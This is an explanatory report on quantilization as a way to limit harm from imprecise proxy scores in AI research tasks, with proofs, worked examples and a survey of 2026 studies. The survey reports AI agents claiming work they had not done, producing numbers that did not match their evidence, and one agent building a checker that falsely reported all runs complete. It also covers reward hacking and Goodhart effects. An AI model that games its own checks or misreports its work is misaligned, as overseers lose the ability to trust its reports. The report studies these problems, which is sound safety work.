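# Quantilization as a way to tolerate imprecise objectives in research tasks

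## Imprecise objectives and research tasks

Quantilization is a method for getting useful work out of an AI system whose objective leaves out part of what its operators care about. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it in a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of a system whose only aim is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Instead of taking the highest-scoring action, as such a system would, a quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions that a trusted source, such as human researchers, would take. This would be useful in research because the people who assign research tasks can rarely write down what a good result is.

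Research tasks such as "find a good definition of harm" and "propose a useful experiment" lack an exact objective, unlike winning a chess game or sorting a list. A good definition fits the cases people already agree on, settles some they don't, and is fruitful in arguments nobody has made yet. An experiment is useful if its result changes what people do next, which may take years to find out. So whoever sets the task substitutes something measurable for what they want, such as a reviewer's rating, a benchmark score or a test with a pass mark. This report calls this substitute the proxy score, U.

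### What ratings, tests and benchmarks miss

Peer review is the rating researchers know best, and it is noisy. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, in 2014 and in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, put the share of accepted papers that a rerun would have rejected at about half. Language models now do this job too. The automated reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reached a balanced accuracy of 69% against the decisions of ICLR, another such conference. The human figure for comparison, 66%, comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, so the two numbers rest on different papers. (Balanced accuracy averages the hit rates on accepted and rejected papers, so a reviewer can't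 do well by rejecting everything.)

Language-model reviewers also tend to err toward approval. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), nine of 12 models called more than 70% of weak research proposals sound, judged against labels derived from ICLR reviews. A stricter prompt cut the average rate of false approvals from 74.0% to 19.9%, but it also cut the share of sound proposals that the models recognized from 91.8% to 36.2%. In *BadScientist* (2025), language-model reviewers accepted papers that an AI agent had deliberately fabricated, at rates of up to 82%, and they often flagged an integrity problem but still gave an accepting score. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites audits in which language-model reviewers marked papers down for disclosing risks and rewarded confident overclaiming, so authors could score higher by leaving the risks out.

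A model may judge a question correctly but leave that judgment out of its written answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly.

A pass mark depends on the judgement of whoever chooses it, even though it looks firmer than a rating. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose small experiments that built on a recent paper and state in advance a threshold that each result would have to pass. On one paper, four agent set-ups tested the same hypothesis. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while one set it at 8 points and failed. The language models that reviewed the evidence judged that all four results supported the hypothesis.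 Across the study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol met their own thresholds in 25% of their sound experiments, against 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, mainly because Astra and Sol used a stricter statistical standard. Yet Astra and Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that the reviewers thought both non-obvious and more than a check of the original paper. Rewarding agents for passing would give them an incentive to set easy thresholds.

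For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, along with the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. About half of the follow-ups have no single number to increase; the task might be to find out where a method breaks down. The team turned the scientists' conditions into rubrics of checkable questions, replacing "is this good science?" with "is the work honest, complete and up to the scientist's standard?" That is a real improvement, though a rubric still covers only what its writer thought to include. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes every grader of this kind as a compression that maps many different pieces of work to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same.

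### What AI agents did in research in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents could turn a research direction into something that looks like a paper. Lee and colleagues had nine agents write 135 of them. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 the paper did not match its own code, in 85 the numbers did not match the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Many papers had several of these faults. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (a type of mathematical function) at two settings but launched them at only one. It then built its completion checker from the launch list instead of the plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge. That doesn't make the grades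 wrong, but *Autonomous Research Agents* warns about using a grader from the same model family as the author.

Agents do better at proposing experiments, at least according to other models. Model judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments in Kanke's study sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the source paper in a non-obvious way. Novelty seems to be a weakness elsewhere too. In a 12-week study, 936 agents chose their own hypotheses. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that the agents' papers scored higher than human preprints on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers had a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

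The split between what is easy to measure and what experts want is clearest in the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. They took the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and had authors from the original papers grade the results as conference reviewers. Each agent got six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, and GPU time. One agent studied the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other had to build a detector of distribution shift for models that make predictions from tables. Distribution shift is a change in the data that makes a model's earlier training a poor guide.

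The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a single script that reproduced all the results, with almost no help. The team fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The experts then scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre". Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals, seen them fail, and concluded too quickly that no usable signal exists.

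The AI reviews available to the agents fell in between. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it mostly returned a "Weak Reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. One outside reviewing tool recommended acceptance on early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight in their final reports.

Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the question in their own way. A rerun of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, which slightly strengthens the result, though stronger models have come out since. A more interesting limit is that the proxies were loose but the agents didn't optimize for them very hard. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours with the logs and found no significant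 reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the designers didn't intend. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

### Why maximizing a proxy score finds its errors

Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) sets out to formalize.

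Suppose an action's score is U = V + e, where V is the value the designers want and e is the error. An action can score highly because V is high or because e is high, and the top-scoring action usually has both. Suppose also that V and e are independent and follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a system picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 proposed actions. The winner's score will be about 5.4 above average, and on average half of that will be error. Its true value will still be about 2.7 above average, but the action with the highest true value would have reached nearly 3.9.

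*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists this as regressional Goodhart, one of four mechanisms, and compares it to picking basketball players on height alone. It is the easiest to handle, because a designer who knows the spread of the errors can discount the scores. In causal Goodhart, the system increases something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained to predict human ratings may reward length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, the system deliberately manipulates the score.

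Extremal Goodhart is the mechanism that matters most for quantilization. The score correlates with the goal over the usual range of outputs, but strong selection picks an output outside that range. Wang and colleagues explain that strongly optimizing against a learned grader leads to outputs that were rare in the grader's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

The severity of this problem depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, so that rare extreme values dominate its average, further optimization can stop helping the true goal or even harm it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the true goal falls to zero under optimization while the error grows without limit. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), Maier, Maier and David argue that nobody can check the tail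 of the error because nobody can write down the true goal, and that harm is a plausible default. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, so treating harm as the default is a judgment, though not an unreasonable one.

The harm from maximizing an imprecise score depends heavily on where the score's error is small. If the error is at most ε on every possible output, maximizing is nearly harmless. The score may overrate the chosen output by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so the chosen output falls at most 2ε short of the best. Suppose instead that the error averages ε over the outputs people ordinarily produce, which experts can check by grading a random sample of ordinary work. An output that turns up with probability p could then have an error as large as ε/p, which is almost no limit for a rare output.

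### A running example: 10,000 proposals

Suppose an AI system has to propose one research project. The base distribution, γ, is a probability distribution over actions that someone trusts to do little harm on average, for instance the proposals that human researchers would make. In this example, γ consists of 10,000 equally likely proposals. One of them has a harmful flaw, because it proposes a new safety test that a dangerous machine would pass and engineers would rely on.

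The hidden cost, c, is the harm an action does that the proxy score fails to register, and it is never negative. For the flawed proposal c is 1,000 units, and for the other 9,999 it is zero. A unit could be a lost working day. The expected value of a quantity is its average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so the expected hidden cost of a random draw from γ is

(9,999/10,000 × 0) + (1/10,000 × 1,000) = 0.1.

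An automated reviewer now scores all 10,000 proposals. It may rank the flawed one first, either by accident or because a test that everything passes gives very clean results. If it does, a system that maximizes the score picks the flawed proposal every time, at a cost of 1,000, which is 10,000 times the base figure. Averaged over all proposals, the reviewer's error from missing the flaw is only 0.1, and a spot check of 100 random proposals would miss the flawed one 99 times out of 100. If the reviewer ranks another proposal first, the cost is zero, but the designers don't know in advance which will happen.

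A policy is any rule for choosing actions, including a random one, and many policies lie between a random draw and strict maximization. An action's density ratio is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under γ. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over actions drawn from the policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

To see how they differ, sort the proposals into two outcomes, flawed and harmless. Under γ their probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.9999. Suppose a policy shifts them to 0.01 and 0.99. The density ratio is 100 for the flawed outcome and about 0.99 for the harmless one, and the KL divergence is

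0.01 × ln(100) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats.

| Policy | Chance of the flawed proposal | Density ratio on it | KL divergence (nats) | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from γ | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The shifted policy | 0.01 | 100 | 0.036 | 10 |
| Maximizer, flawed proposal ranked first | 1 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 1,000 |

A divergence of 0.036 nats is a small departure from γ on average, since 99 choices in 100 are still harmless. But the expected cost is 100 times higher than under γ, because the density ratio on the one harmful proposal is 100.

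## The quantilizer and its cost guarantee

Unlike the shifted policy, a quantilizer limits the density ratio of every action. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, where q is a fraction the designers choose. This limit is enough to prove the cost guarantee.

### Taylor's definition

Taylor presented the idea in an online post in September 2015 and then in the workshop paper. LessWrong's index page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. Taken literally, the definition requires a base probability and a proxy score for every available action, which nobody has for research proposals.

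The designers supply the base distribution γ, the proxy score U and a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1. The quantilizer sorts the actions from highest to lowest score, using the average score when an action's outcome is uncertain. Starting at the top, it adds up the actions' base probabilities until the total reaches q. It then picks one of the actions it counted at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ.

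The running total will rarely land exactly on q. Some action, the threshold action, takes it past q, and only the part of that action's probability that still fits is counted. To write this down, let B(a) be the total base probability of all actions that score higher than a, and suppose for now that no two actions have the same score. The quantilizer's probability of picking a is

- Q(a) = γ(a)/q, if B(a) + γ(a) ≤ q (the action fits entirely)
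- Q(a) = (q − B(a))/q, if B(a) < q < B(a) + γ(a) (the threshold action)
- Q(a) = 0, if B(a) ≥ q (the action is too far down the list)

Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here is a case with four proposals and q = 0.2:

| Proposal | Proxy score | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
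| C | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

A and B use up 0.15 of the 0.2, which leaves 0.05 for C, so C gets probability 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Without the threshold rule, C would get 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, which isn't a probability. The average score rises from 4.2 under γ to 7.0 under the quantilizer.

A quantilizer needs a rule for actions with tied scores. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the workshop paper's theorems with proofs and allows tied actions to be put in any order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) and Taylor's 2015 post split the remaining probability among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. The cost guarantee holds under both rules, but the resulting probabilities can differ. If B and C both scored 7, the proportional rule would give B about 0.21 and C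 about 0.54, while putting B first would give them 0.50 and 0.25.

At q = 1, the quantilizer keeps every action and imitates γ. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximizer, and in the table it always picks A once q is 0.05 or less. But it maximizes only over actions γ could produce, because an action with a base probability of zero has probability zero at every q.

### Why the expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost

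Taylor's theorem is that, for any hidden cost c that is never negative,

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q,

where E_Q and E_γ are expected values under the quantilizer and under the base distribution. The proof has three steps.

1. For every action a, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. An action that fits entirely has exactly this probability, and an action too far down has zero. For the threshold action, the part that fits, q − B(a), is smaller than γ(a), so its probability is smaller than γ(a)/q.
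2. Multiply both sides by c(a). Since c(a) is never negative, the inequality keeps its direction: Q(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q.
3. Add this up over all actions. The left side becomes E_Q[c] and the right side becomes E_γ[c]/q.

So a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, which are the figures MIRI gives.

These steps don't use the proxy score. The score determines which actions the quantilizer favours, but q limits how much it can favour them. The inequality would still hold if a reviewer ranked the proposals by length, or in exactly the wrong order. This makes the guarantee interesting for research tasks, where the designers know that the score is wrong somewhere but don't know where.

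Only the second step needs an assumption, that the cost can't be negative. Taylor suggests one way to meet it, defining c(a) as how much worse the action leaves things than doing nothing would, or zero if it leaves them no worse. An action's hidden benefits then don't offset its harm.

The cost guarantee also bounds the probability of any unwanted kind of action. Let c(a) be 1 for actions of that kind and 0 for all others, so that the expected cost is the probability of choosing one. If that probability is p under γ, it is at most p/q under the quantilizer. For example, if 1 in 1,000 human proposals rests on a fabricated citation, a 0.05-quantilizer's proposal will rest on one with probability at most 2%, even if the reviewer strongly favors such proposals.

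Designers can use this version without estimating how much harm a disaster would do. They can also use it to choose q. Setting q to p/δ or higher keeps the chance of an event with base probability p at or below a tolerable level δ. If p = 0.0001 and the tolerance is 1%, a q of 0.01 is enough. But someone has to know p, and estimating it directly for a rare event takes many examples.

### The 10,000 proposals again

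The running example has one flawed proposal, with a hidden cost of 1,000, and an expected cost of 0.1 under γ. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the 100 best-scoring proposals and picks each of them with a probability of 1%. Suppose the automated reviewer ranks the flawed proposal somewhere in the top 100. The expected cost is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10,

and the bound is 0.1/0.01, which is also 10. The bound is therefore tight, meaning that no smaller number would be correct in general.

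| q | Proposals kept | Chance of the flawed proposal, if ranked first | Expected hidden cost | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.00015 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 667 | 667 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At q = 0.00015, the second-ranked proposal is the threshold action, and only half of its base probability fits within the top q. The quantilizer therefore picks the first proposal with probability two thirds and the second with probability one third. At q = 0.0001, only one proposal is left and the quantilizer is a maximizer. The bound of 1,000 is still correct but uninformative, because no policy could have an expected cost above 1,000 here.

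The costs reach the bound because all of the harm lies inside the fraction kept. If the reviewer ranks the flawed proposal 101st, the 0.01-quantilizer never picks it and the cost is zero. If the flawed proposal is equally likely to have any rank, it has a 1% chance of making the top 100 and then a 1% chance of being selected, for a total probability of 0.0001, the same as under γ. The expected cost can be 1/q times as high as under γ if the score ranks harmful actions highly, but it is much lower than that if the score is unrelated to harm.

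### Why no other policy does better

Two further results of Taylor's show that no policy can score higher while giving the same protection as the limit on the density ratio.

Suppose the designers know that the expected hidden cost under γ is at most k, but have no idea which actions carry it. Take any policy S, and let t be its largest density ratio, that is, the largest value of S(a)/γ(a). Then the worst expected cost that S could have is exactly t × k. It can't be higher, by the same three steps with t in place of 1/q. And it can be that high, because all of the cost might belong to the action a* on which S has its largest density ratio. Give that action a cost of k/γ(a*) and every other action a cost of zero. Then

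E_γ[c] = γ(a*) × k/γ(a*) = k

E_S[c] = S(a*) × k/γ(a*) = t × k.

So any policy with a density ratio above 1/q has a worst-case expected cost above k/q, the quantilizer's maximum. In the table of four proposals, a policy that picked A half the time would have a density ratio of 10 and a worst case of 10k, compared with 5k for the quantilizer. If S sometimes takes an action that γ never takes, the expected cost of S has no upper bound, because that action can have any cost without raising the expected cost under γ.

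Assuming that all the harm falls on the action the policy favours most is pessimistic, since usually nobody deliberately puts it there. But a flawed score can put it there by accident, as when the reviewer ranks the flawed safety test first for its clean results.

It remains to show that, among all policies with density ratios of at most 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. Call the threshold action's score m, and let S be any other policy that respects the limit. The probabilities of each policy add up to 1, so subtracting the constant m from every score changes nothing in the comparison:

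E_Q[U] − E_S[U] = Σ (Q(a) − S(a)) × (U(a) − m).

Now look at each term of the sum.

- If a scores above m, the quantilizer already gives it the full γ(a)/q, and S can't give it more. Both brackets are zero or positive.
- If a scores below m, the quantilizer gives it nothing, and S can't give it less than nothing. Both brackets are zero or negative, so their product is zero or positive.
- If a scores exactly m, the second bracket is zero.

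No term is negative, so the quantilizer's expected score is at least as high as that of S. In the table of four proposals, moving a quarter of the probability from B to C would keep every density ratio within the limit of 5 but lower the average score from 7.0 to 6.5.

Taken together, the results mean that a designer who wants a higher expected score than the q-quantilizer's has to accept a density ratio above 1/q, and with it a worse worst case. They can also be put into one number. If the hidden cost accounts for everything by which the score overstates an action's true value, the expected true value is at least

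E_Q[U] − k/q.

Carey proves a slightly more general form of this and also studies scores that understate the value, where the result changes. Suppose k is 0.3 in the case of the four proposals. Imitating γ guarantees a true value of 4.2 − 0.3 = 3.9. Always picking A guarantees only 9 − 0.3/0.05 = 3, while the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 7 − 0.3/0.2 = 5.5. (With other numbers imitation can come out ahead, for instance when the scores barely differ.)

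Discarding the very highest scorers, where the score may be least trustworthy, gains nothing under Taylor's assumptions. A policy that skips the top 0.1% and draws from the next 1% has the same density ratio of 100 on everything it keeps as a policy that draws from the top 1%, so its worst case is the same and its score is lower. Discarding the top can raise the guaranteed value if designers know something more, such as that the reviewer's errors grow with the score, because the worst case in the proof is then no longer the relevant one. But they would need evidence about the errors at extreme scores, which are the hardest to check.

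### Picking one action by a weighted sum

There is a simpler way of staying close to γ, which is to subtract a penalty for unusual actions from the score. The system would pick the single action with the highest value of

U(a) + λ log γ(a),

where λ is a number that sets the weight of the penalty. An action that γ rarely takes has a very negative log γ(a), so it needs a much better score to win.

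This rule has no cost guarantee because it always takes a single action with certainty. That action's density ratio is 1/γ(a), which the designers can't directly control. The running example is the worst case because all 10,000 proposals have the same base probability, so each gets the same penalty (about −9.2λ) and the ranking doesn't change. If the reviewer ranks the flawed proposal first, the system picks it for every value of λ.

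When base probabilities are unequal, the penalty affects which proposal the rule picks, but the choice changes abruptly with λ. In the table of four proposals, using natural logarithms, the rule picks A, the rarest, for every λ up to about 2.4 and D, the most common, above that. It never picks B or C. A small increase in λ near 2.4 therefore lowers the density ratio from 20 to 1.7. A quantilizer's designers set the limit on this ratio directly, and a small change in q changes the probabilities only slightly.

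The problem is worse for real proposals, because there are so many ways to write one. Suppose γ gives each word of a 500-word proposal a probability of one quarter, given the words before it. The whole text then has a base probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a policy that always produces exactly that text has a density ratio of about 10³⁰¹. Carey considers the limiting case of a continuum of actions, where each single action has a base probability of zero and a policy that settles on one of them can do unboundedly badly. A 0.01-quantilizer avoids this by spreading its choice over an enormous number of texts, each at most 100 times as likely as under γ.

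The weighted sum still helps, because it steers a system away from strange proposals, and a single ordinary-looking proposal is usually harmless. Carey wrote in 2019 that all the published algorithms he knew of for combining reinforcement learning (training by reward) with imitation were variations on a weighted sum. One adds an opening phase of pure imitation, and another ignores demonstrations that did worse than the system expects to do itself. Carey notes that none of them was meant to cope with errors in the reward, and that such errors can make their losses arbitrarily severe. Penalizing the KL divergence of a whole policy is a different method, since it can leave the choice random.

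### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The theorem bounds the expected cost, which is an average over runs. In the running example at q = 0.01, the expected cost is 10, but 99 runs in 100 cost nothing and one costs 1,000. The average is the right measure for someone who can absorb the occasional loss, but the corollary is more useful for someone who can't, because it directly limits the chance of the disaster.

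The theorem also does not guarantee good output. If the reviewer's scores are random noise, the quantilizer's proposals are on average no better than a random human proposal. A biased reviewer does more damage. Suppose one human proposal in five overstates its case, and the reviewer prefers those that do. At q = 0.2 or below, the quantilizer may pick only overstated proposals, which the bound allows because p/q is at least 1. A small q therefore does not protect against common faults. The method is suited to faults that trusted people rarely commit, like the one in the running example.

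A q-quantilizer's expected cost can be up to 1/q times that of its base distribution γ. If γ has an expected cost of 50, the quantilizer's could therefore reach 5,000 at q = 0.01. Quantilizing is worthwhile only if there are grounds for trusting γ.

MIRI notes a less obvious version of this problem, in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If half of all research proposals eventually did 1,000 units of good and the other half 1,000 units of harm, for reasons no reviewer could see, a random proposal would be neutral on average, and people might reasonably call γ safe. But c measures only harm, so E_γ[c] would be 500. A quantilizer could end up choosing mostly from the harmful half, so the harm would no longer be offset by the good. In 2015, Taylor raised the open question of how often ordinary actions are like this. This seems worrying for research, where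 the long-run effects of a result are often large and hard to predict. MIRI also lists repeated games as a weakness, because the factor of 1/q can compound from one decision to the next.

### Satisficing

Quantilization was a new response to an older idea, that an agent which settles for "good enough" might be safer than one that insists on the best. The economist Herbert Simon called accepting any option that clears a threshold "satisficing". Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, traces the concept to Simon's essay "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice", in which Simon argued that classical rules of choice demand more calculation than any human can do. In AI safety, the hope is instead that a system which doesn't need the highest score will have no reason to look for bizarre ways of getting it.

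A threshold is too loose a specification, though, because it doesn't determine which passing proposal gets chosen. If the threshold is 90, a satisficer may choose any proposal that scores at least 90, including the top-scoring one. If the reviewer ranks the flawed proposal in the running example first, a satisficer could choose it every time and still be following its rule.

MIRI describes quantilization as a formalization of satisficing. Quantilization adds a rule for choosing among the acceptable options. A satisficer that draws proposals at random from γ and stops at the first one that scores 90 or more is a quantilizer, because its choices follow γ restricted to the acceptable proposals. Its q is the share of γ that clears the threshold. If 100 of the 10,000 proposals do, q is 0.01 and the expected cost is at most 100 times that of γ. A satisficer that searches in some other way, such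 as by having a clever planner construct a proposal that passes, has no such limit on its expected cost.

The equivalence also shows a risk in setting a threshold by score, because a threshold that sounds modest can imply a very large cost factor. If only one human proposal in a million scores 90 or more, a satisficer with a threshold of 90 is a quantilizer with q = 0.000001 and a cost factor of a million. Designers who fix q instead know the cost factor in advance and learn the resulting score afterwards.

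The standard objection to satisficing is that building a maximizer is a very effective way to clear a threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating its decisions in this way if doing so would be bizarre under γ. The corollary only limits how likely delegation is. If human researchers would hand the task to an unrestrained maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. The protection therefore depends on how rarely the people whose behavior γ describes would delegate, and they will do so more often if handing research to powerful AI systems becomes ordinary practice.

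## Which errors in the objective the guarantee tolerates

The proof of the cost guarantee assumes that the hidden cost c is never negative, so it accounts only for harm. Real scores can be too high or too low. A reviewer may overrate a polished paper with a fatal flaw and underrate a clumsy one that later starts a new field. Carey worked out what a quantilizer can still guarantee when both kinds of error occur, and the conditions under which a different policy does better.

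### The robust reward problem

Carey splits an action's true value V into two parts:

V(a) = U(a) + I(a).

U is the proxy score, and the "implicit reward" I is everything the score leaves out. I is positive when an action is better than its score suggests and negative when it is worse. Taylor's hidden cost c is the special case in which I is never positive and c = −I.

If I could be anything at all, no policy could promise anything, since a huge loss might sit on whatever the policy chose. Carey therefore assumes that the base distribution γ, which in his setting consists of human demonstrations of the task, is acceptable on average:

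E_γ[I] ≥ −k.

A policy's guarantee is then its expected true value under the least favourable I that meets this condition. Carey's online post *When to use quantilization* justifies the condition on the grounds that teachers may forget to mention some failures in the objective but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. A comment below the post questions this, because if every teacher in a school teaches to the test as hard as possible, nothing limits how much of their measured performance is counterfeit. Researchers similarly write for reviewers, so k could be large for research.

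The condition limits only the average of I, so gains can offset losses. Demonstrations can therefore satisfy it with k = 0 and still include terrible actions. How much this matters depends on how large the gains can be.

### When hidden gains have a limit

Suppose no action is worth more than its score plus some number G. Then G − I(a) is never negative, so Taylor's theorem applies to it as if it were a hidden cost. Its average under γ is at most G + k, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (G + k)/q. Rearranging gives Carey's guarantee:

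E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − G(1 − q)/q.

With G = 0, this is the bound from the previous section. Carey also shows that for any policy whose largest density ratio is 1/q, there is some I that meets the conditions and under which the policy's expected true value is no higher than this figure. So the best available guarantee always comes from a quantilizer, though possibly the one with q = 1, which is imitation.

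G affects which q is best. The four proposals from the previous section have scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 and base probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60. With k = 0.3, the guaranteed true values are:

| Policy | G = 0 | G = 0.5 | G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick A | 3.0 | −6.5 | −16.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.15 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 5.25 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| Imitation, q = 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

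The best q is 0.15 when there are no hidden gains, 0.4 when they can reach 0.5, and 1 when they can reach 1. Allowing hidden gains lowers the guarantee because gains on common proposals leave room for larger hidden losses on rare ones. With no hidden gains (G = 0), proposal A can fall at most 6 below its score. If the other three proposals can each gain 1, A can fall 25 below its score while the average error stays at −0.3.

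A maximizer hardly ever has the best guarantee. As q shrinks, k/q grows without limit, so the score of the top fraction would have to grow at least as fast as 1/q to compensate. *When to use quantilization* treats this as a pathological case. It can't happen if reviewers score on a scale with a top mark and no single output has much probability under γ.

For a more extreme example, suppose that the reviewer's 100 favourites among the 10,000 proposals each have a hidden loss of 1,000, and the other 9,900 each have a hidden gain of about 10.1. The losses and gains cancel, so a random draw is worth its score on average, and k = 0. But a 0.01-quantilizer draws only from the 100 bad proposals, so it loses 1,000 on every run. Carey's formula gives the same figure, since 99 × 10.1 is about 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer would lose about 91 on average, and a 0.5-quantilizer about 10.

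Grading a sample of ordinary proposals might not reveal the problem. If an expert checked 50 of them at random, there would be about a 60% chance that all 50 turned out slightly better than expected.

One proposal with a hidden gain of 100,000 would balance the losses as well as 9,900 proposals that each had the same small hidden gain. The single large gain seems more typical of research, and it would be a strange coincidence for so many proposals to have the same small one.

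### When hidden losses have a limit

Now suppose that no action can fall more than L below its score, while hidden gains have no limit. A maximizer is then sure of the top score minus L. Imitation is sure of the average score under γ minus k. Carey's proof shows that no policy has a better guarantee than the better of these two. (The printed theorem makes a stronger claim, that no policy's guarantee exceeds either figure. That can't be right, because whichever of the two policies has the higher guarantee would break the rule.)

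In the four-proposal example, a 0.2-quantilizer never picks D. In the worst case, A, B and C each have the full loss L, and a hidden gain on D keeps the average under γ at −0.3. The quantilizer gets no protection from staying close to γ, and it gives up some score compared with always picking A:

| Policy | Guarantee if L = 2 | Guarantee if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick A | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
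| Imitation | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Some research tasks are plausibly of this kind. If a scientist asks for a list of ideas and discards the bad ones, a bad idea wastes a few minutes of reading, so the system may as well offer its top-scoring ideas. The same is true of a candidate proof that a formal proof checker will accept or reject. The flawed safety test in the running example is different because engineers would rely on it and nobody would notice the flaw in time.

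### When neither has a limit

If hidden gains and losses can both be arbitrarily large, imitating γ is the only policy with any guarantee. Carey proves this by noting that any other policy must take some action more often than γ does and another less often. A large loss on the first action and a balancing gain on the second leave the average under γ unchanged but lower the policy's average.

The 0.2-quantilizer in the earlier example picks A five times as often as γ does and never picks D. If A has a hidden loss of 20,000 and D has a hidden gain of about 1,667, the two cancel under γ, because 0.05 × 20,000 and 0.6 × 1,667 are both about 1,000. The quantilizer picks A a quarter of the time, so it loses 5,000 on average. Multiplying the hidden loss and gain by a million multiplies this average loss by a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.99 would lose much less in each case, but its loss has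 no upper limit either.

*When to use quantilization* puts fully general, autonomous tasks in this category because their actions can have complicated effects far into the future. For these tasks, the remaining option is to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-quality work much faster, but not better work. Carey's experiments include two simulated control tasks in this category, where the theory gave no guarantee for the quantilizers.

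### Research whose value the score misses

Reviewers' ratings have a maximum, but the value of a research result has almost no limit. A paper that opens a new field may get the same rating as a competent follow-up study. G would then have to be as large as the value of the most important result γ could produce. At q = 0.01, the formula subtracts 99 × G, which makes the guarantee worthless. Carey's results therefore suggest imitation if designers want a guarantee on the total value of research.

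Designers can use a weaker condition that counts only the harmful part of the implicit reward as the hidden cost c, without letting gains offset it, and requires c to be small on average. The cost guarantee then holds however large the gains are.

In the example with 100 bad proposals, the average implicit reward under γ is zero, but the average harm is 10, since one proposal in 100 does 1,000 units of harm. The bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 10/0.01 = 1,000, which is exactly how much harm it does. Designers who measured harm separately would know that q = 0.01 was a bad choice.

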